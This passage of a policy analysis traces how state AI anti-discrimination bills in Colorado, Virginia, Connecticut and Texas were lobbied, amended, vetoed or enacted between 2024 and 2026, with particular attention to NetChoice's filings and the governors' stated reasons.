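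The working group's draft also resolved the liability dispute by making the developer responsible if a system discriminated when used as intended, and the deployer responsible if it had altered the system or used it in some other way. The legislature adopted the draft almost unchanged. Its main amendment concerned the 90-day grace period for fixing violations, which Rodriguez had called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The legislature shortened the period to 60 days and set it to expire in 2030.

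### NetChoice's requests on the new rules

The new law left important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. In July 2026, Patrick Hedger sent him comments in which NetChoice (2026) said that its members would be both developers and deployers under the law. It asked for rules that would:

- apply the law only where a decision-maker "substantially relies" on a system's output;
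- exempt developers of general-purpose technology when a customer configures it for consequential decisions;
- accept notices that companies already send under federal credit law, and let them put the new notice in an existing privacy policy;
- protect trade secrets and limit disclosures to factual, uncontroversial information;
- let the cost, the number of decisions and the size of the company determine how much human review is reasonable.

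The first request matters most because it determines who must comply. The statute already excludes trivial uses, but under NetChoice's test a hospital could also argue that its recruiters looked at the software's ranking without substantially relying on it, and then owe a rejected applicant nothing under the law. NetChoice's concern about breadth has some basis, though. It noted that the definition of ADMT, read literally, could cover calendar software or a fitness tracker.

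Weiser's office published draft rules in August and a revised version in October. The August draft extended duties to midstream developers (Byte Back, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with NetChoice's wish for narrower developer duties. The October draft leans against NetChoice's request on reliance. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, explains that the draft presumes material influence whenever a decision-maker has reviewed an output about a person and the decision is consistent with that output. The hospital could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its recruiter had independently reviewed the application.

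Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may simply agree with the software. The criticism is fair, but only the hospital has records of how its recruiter decided. Without a presumption, an applicant or the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

At a hearing on October 26, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules were published. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. EPIC and two other consumer groups complained that the draft still let deployers evade responsibility. By early December, the start date had not changed and there was no sign of final rules.

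The April order in xAI's lawsuit gave the company 28 days after a replacement law passed to file a new request for an injunction or amend its complaint, if necessary. That period ended in June, and no later filing or ruling has been found.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The federal government continued its campaign against SB 24-205 after Colorado repealed it. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement warning companies that they could be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the proposal specifically mentions the 2024 law, which Colorado had already replaced.

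A policy statement announces how an agency intends to enforce the law and cannot repeal a state statute. This one would probably have little effect on SB 26-189, which requires companies to disclose and explain their use of AI rather than change its results. The statement could still discourage a company from adjusting a hiring tool to reduce disparities, even where discrimination law gives the company good reason to do so.

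NetChoice used its July comments to the FTC to call for federal preemption. Others who usually defend online speech attacked the FTC's AI policy proposal. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) opposed the proposal by citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, the decision NetChoice had cited against Colorado. The FTC had not published a final version by early December.

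### Why Colorado gave up the 2024 law

Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. The August 2025 special session partly supports his claim, because his compromise collapsed once the industry rejected it. But the same lobbying failed to win repeal or even a long delay. As the law's sponsor, he also had reason to blame its opponents rather than its design.

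His second reason was that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction" on AI. The xAI lawsuit cannot explain the content of the new law, because the working group published its draft several weeks before xAI sued. Trump's executive order of December 2025 came early enough to influence the group, and the prospect of a long court fight may have made legislators more willing to accept its draft. Federal pressure did not stop California, Texas and Utah from continuing with their own AI rules.

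Polis had doubts about the law before either the order or the lawsuit. He asked for changes on the day he signed the bill, put it before the special session and chose the group that wrote its replacement. He has often sided with technology companies on other bills. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) reports that he vetoed at least five such bills in 2026, including one to limit the use of AI to set prices and wages. Polis could not repeal the law alone, but his position meant its defenders could not expect him to sign a stronger version.

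Weiser's testimony is the best evidence that the law had real defects, because he supported some regulation and would have had to enforce the law. In 2025 he suggested that deployers might only need to disclose their use of AI, which is close to what the 2026 law requires of them. But he also wanted developers to test their systems, and the new law dropped that requirement. The defects he identified can explain why deployers no longer have to write impact assessments, but not why developers have no duty to check for discrimination. The more likely cause of that is the bargaining in Polis's working group, which included industry representatives.

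## Virginia, Connecticut and Texas: what NetChoice asked for and what happened

NetChoice asked for vetoes in Virginia in 2025 and Connecticut in 2026, but only Virginia's governor vetoed the bill. Connecticut's two earlier bills, both numbered SB 2, failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto them, and no NetChoice filing on either has been found. In Texas, NetChoice opposed TRAIGA after its sponsor had already removed most of the duties on private companies. The enacted version also lacks the provision on political viewpoints that NetChoice had criticised.

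### Virginia: the veto of HB 2094

HB 2094 passed the Virginia Senate by two votes and the House of Delegates by four in February 2025. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of both chambers (Andrews, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*), so the bill's opponents only had to persuade Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto it.

NetChoice's published request for a veto of HB 2094 is three short, undated paragraphs, and a longer version has not been found. NetChoice most likely wrote it between the bill's passage and the veto on March 24. It told Governor Youngkin that policymakers faced "a fork in the road" between the balanced approach recommended by a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives and the European model, which NetChoice said HB 2094 followed. However, the task force was advising Congress and published its report before HB 2094 existed, so it did not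 evaluate the bill.

Two of NetChoice's allies wrote at greater length. One, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), complained on February 19 that the General Assembly had not checked whether Virginia law already covered the harms in question and that HB 2094 did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act. It also pointed out that the bill, unlike the state's privacy act, had no explicit relief for small businesses.

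The R Street Institute (2025) sent its letter a day later. Like NetChoice, it compared the bill to European regulation. It added that HB 2094 conflicted with the new Trump administration's policy, citing the president's January order on AI and a speech in Paris by Vice President JD Vance. Its warning about frivolous lawsuits was one of its weaker points, because only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and companies would have had 45 days to correct a violation.

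Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24. Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* quotes him calling it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" that would undermine the state's economic progress. He also said existing laws protected consumers and that the bill was hardest on small firms and start-ups without large legal departments.

| Argument | NetChoice's published request | US Chamber | R Street | Youngkin's stated reasons |
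|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill would hold back innovation or growth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing law should come first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small firms would suffer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bill followed a European model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The bill conflicted with Trump's AI policy | No | No | Yes | No |

Youngkin's reasons for the veto were closest to the US Chamber's. This is weak evidence that the Chamber persuaded him, since almost every business group that opposed these bills talked about existing law and small firms. The evidence connecting the veto with NetChoice is weaker still, because his reasons did not include its main comparison, which was with Europe. Four days before the veto, the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) named Chamber of Progress, R Street and the US Chamber as critics of the bill, but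 not NetChoice.

Youngkin also cited the state's safeguards in his veto message. In 2024 he had signed an executive order that set AI standards for state agencies and created a task force. Those standards applied to the government's own use of AI, so they did not help people turned down by a private employer or bank. The bill's sponsor, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, had already argued that the state needed legislation because a law's requirements would not expire when a governor left office.

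Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments, as Andrews points out. An outright veto suggests he objected to its basic design and not just to particular clauses. The Transparency Coalition, which had supported HB 2094, hoped legislators would take up the issue again. It is unclear whether they did in 2026, under Youngkin's Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger.

### Connecticut: why SB 2 failed twice

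Senator James Maroney tried three times to regulate private companies' use of AI, and the bill that succeeded covered the fewest kinds of decision.

| | SB 2 (2024) | SB 2 (2025) | SB 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on discrimination when the Senate voted | Duty of reasonable care across many kinds of decision | Removed before the vote | Rules on employment only |
| Senate vote | 24–12 | 32–4 | 32–4 |
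| House vote | None | None | 131–17 |
| Lamont's position | Threatened a veto | Threatened a veto | Expected to sign |
| Known NetChoice filings | None | None | Testimony and a veto request |

Other trade groups led the opposition in 2024. At a hearing on February 29, Christopher Gilrein of TechNet asked legislators to postpone the rules for private companies until the next session. He had served on a state working group that agreed on subjects such as deepfakes and workforce training but not on those rules. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) warned that the bill might discourage innovation. CBIA's account of the hearing, *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024), also quotes the State Privacy & Security Coalition, an industry group. It does not mention NetChoice, but it does not list every witness.

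Technology companies disagreed about the bill. Microsoft and IBM favoured it, and Maroney said Google had moved from opposition to neutrality, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). Google's parent company belongs to NetChoice, so at least one large member had stopped opposing the bill by the time the Senate voted. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,000 mostly small and mid-sized companies, still opposed it.

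The Senate passed SB 2 on April 24 without a Republican vote. Matt Ritter, the Democratic speaker of the House, then had to decide whether to hold a vote there. Lamont had said only that he was concerned, and Ritter wanted the governor's office to say openly that he would veto the bill. Lamont did so in early May, telling the Connecticut Post that he would rather work with a group of other states. SB 2 died on May 8, when the session ended without a House vote, as CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) reported. Nine days later, Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's nearly identical bill.

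Lamont, a former businessman, feared that the bill would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier, according to Newsday (2024). The US Chamber made similar points in a letter asking Ritter for more time. But Ritter had told Maroney before the Senate vote that he was unlikely to call the bill for a vote unless it addressed the administration's concerns. The governor's opposition therefore explains what happened in the House better than any one trade group's letter does.

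Maroney introduced a new SB 2 in 2025. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarises the testimony from that February's hearing, and NetChoice is not in it. The opponents it lists include:

- Chamber of Progress, which estimated that compliance would cost about $224 million in Connecticut;
- the R Street Institute and the Yankee Institute, a Connecticut think tank that favours free markets;
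- the State Privacy & Security Coalition, which wanted the bill to cover only systems whose decisions no human reviewed;
- hospitals and bankers, who asked for exemptions;
- the American Staffing Association, which said that agencies could not notify everyone whose résumé they screened.

Workday, which sells hiring software, supported the bill's general approach but asked for changes. The state's NAACP opposed the bill unless legislators closed its loopholes.

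The most important critic was Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's commissioner of economic development. He told the committee that the anti-discrimination rules were unnecessary, that regulating AI so early was risky, and that companies might leave the state instead of complying. He wanted Connecticut to work with its neighbours if Congress did not act. He later said that a state with 1% of the country's population should not be among the first to regulate AI, according to CT Mirror (2025).

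Maroney made large concessions to win Lamont's support. On May 14, he rewrote the sections on algorithmic discrimination to encourage rather than require companies to act, then removed them within hours, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The revised bill still required companies to tell consumers when they used AI and let people appeal decisions based on incorrect information. The Senate passed it 32 to 4. Senator Gary Winfield voted for it but said that it had "a glaring hole in it", according to *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (Craven, 2025).

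On the day of the vote, Lamont told reporters he was still worried about a "patchwork quilt of regulations" and about Connecticut being stricter than most states. He also thought the state's consumer protection laws were already strong. The bill went onto the House calendar two days later, but Ritter never called it for a vote. In a July statement, *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2025), Maroney's office also attributed the bill's failure to Lamont's veto threat.

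Lamont still opposed the bill after Maroney removed the duties on discrimination, so those duties cannot have been his only objection. He did not want Connecticut to regulate business use of AI ahead of most other states. NetChoice makes the same argument, but Lamont was making it two years before NetChoice's first known filing on Maroney's bills. By 2026, NetChoice was quoting his administration's concerns to legislators as a reason to reject SB 5.

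### Connecticut: SB 5 becomes law

Maroney took a narrower approach in 2026 with SB 5, which kept employment but dropped housing, lending and most of the other consequential decisions. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) describes the version that the committee approved in March. Employers would have had to tell people when automated technology was a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring, firing or discipline. Workers and applicants could have examined and corrected data from third parties, much as borrowers can correct their credit reports. That version did not require an impact assessment, which the Connecticut AFL-CIO asked the committee to add.

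NetChoice submitted its testimony on March 3. It supported the bill's training programmes, including a state AI academy, and asked the committee to pass them separately. It opposed the employment rules because it thought they largely duplicated existing discrimination law. Chamber of Progress, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the state's bankers and hospitals joined it in opposition. CBIA also liked the training programmes, but called the employment rules unnecessary and asked for an exemption for small businesses.

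The committee approved SB 5 on March 16. The Senate amended and passed it in April, and the House passed it on May 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). On May 6, NetChoice asked Lamont to veto it. Pluribus News had already reported that Lamont was expected to sign, so the request had little chance of success, and the bill became law.

NetChoice told Lamont that the Senate's amendment had not fixed the bill's defects. It again asked him to separate the training programmes from the rules for companies, and to wait for a federal framework. SB 5 also covers AI companions and personalised social media feeds for minors, and most of NetChoice's constitutional arguments concerned those parts.

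The employment rules may have become lighter between March and May. In its testimony, NetChoice had objected to detailed explanations of adverse decisions, opportunities to correct data, and appeals. In its veto request, it described the final rules as requiring information-sharing between developers and deployers, disclosure to applicants, and detailed notices. If the Senate did remove the appeals, NetChoice was not the only group that had asked for changes. The New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association had called the appeal process unclear and proposed human review in its place.

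NetChoice's prediction that employers would abandon audited hiring tools looks weaker in light of the committee's report. The March version made anti-bias testing a defence against discrimination claims, to encourage employers to test. NetChoice's veto request does not discuss that provision, although it refers to "the very anti-bias technologies the bill purports to encourage". If the provision survived in the final law, employers would have a good reason to keep tested tools rather than rely on untested ones.

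The bill's narrower scope is the most likely reason Lamont accepted it. O'Keefe, who had attacked SB 2 a year earlier, praised SB 5's AI academy and a proposed AI policy office within his department. The committee's summary of his testimony records no objection to the employment rules. Lamont had always supported training and research, and SB 5 contained much of both. The federal pressure that NetChoice emphasised did not change the result, even though Trump's order against state AI laws was by then five months old.

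### Texas: from the first draft to HB 149

Representative Giovanni Capriglione released his first draft of TRAIGA in October 2024. It followed the Colorado model and also banned some uses of AI. A Republican sponsor in a large conservative state gave the model a chance to spread beyond Democratic-controlled states, and free-market groups reacted quickly.

Twenty-four people signed *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, an R Street Institute letter against the draft. They represented groups such as Americans for Tax Reform, Americans for Prosperity and the National Taxpayers Union. They wanted Texas to copy Utah's lighter rules and warned that the draft's costs would drive away investment and help "Big Tech" at the expense of small companies. NetChoice did not sign, but one of its grant recipients, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, did.

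Capriglione kept the main features of the draft when he filed HB 1709 in December. In March 2025 he filed a different bill, HB 149, which dropped the requirements that private companies use reasonable care against discrimination and write impact assessments. This was the largest change in TRAIGA's history. It came before NetChoice's first known filing on the subject and ten days before Youngkin's veto, so the veto cannot have caused it. The conservative opposition in Texas and the change of administration in Washington are more plausible causes, but there is no direct evidence of how much either influenced Capriglione.

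NetChoice testified against HB 149 in the House that spring. It did not object to the bill's limits on government misuse of AI or to a narrow provision on child sexual abuse material. It opposed the bill because of a provision on political viewpoints, a definition of intent it considered unclear, and a growing patchwork of state laws while the Trump administration was still working out its own policy.

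The viewpoint provision would have treated political opinion as a protected characteristic and restricted social media companies' use of AI to moderate content. NetChoice compared it to HB 20, the 2021 Texas law at issue in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Americans for Prosperity (2025) cited the same case in its testimony that April and warned legislators that the provision would invite a lawsuit. The warning was credible because the Supreme Court majority had written in *Moody* that Texas could not override platforms' editorial choices simply to achieve a better balance of views.

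Organised opposition had almost disappeared by May 1, when a Senate committee heard the bill. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) shows nobody registered against it and does not include NetChoice. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported the bill. TechNet, the Texas Association of Business and Americans for Prosperity registered as neutral, although Americans for Prosperity had signed the letter against the original draft.

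Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The results for NetChoice's three objections were mixed:

| NetChoice's objection | Enacted HB 149 |
|---|---|
| The viewpoint provision would restrict content moderation | Contains no such provision |
| An unclear definition of intent would make companies liable for what users prompt | Does not define intent in general, but protects a company when someone else puts its system to a prohibited use |
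| The law would add to the patchwork | Passed without waiting for federal legislation |

The law keeps a related ban on AI systems whose sole purpose is to infringe constitutional rights. This ban is much narrower than a rule on content moderation, because a platform that removes posts under its own standards has some other purpose. NetChoice and Americans for Prosperity both asked legislators to drop the viewpoint provision, so its removal cannot be credited to NetChoice alone. But legislators had a particular reason to take NetChoice's objection seriously, because it had taken Texas to the Supreme Court over a similar law.

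HB 149 also bans companies from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the bill, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. If the hospital chain's software passed women at half the rate of men, the attorney general would need further evidence that the hospital or the developer had meant to disadvantage women.
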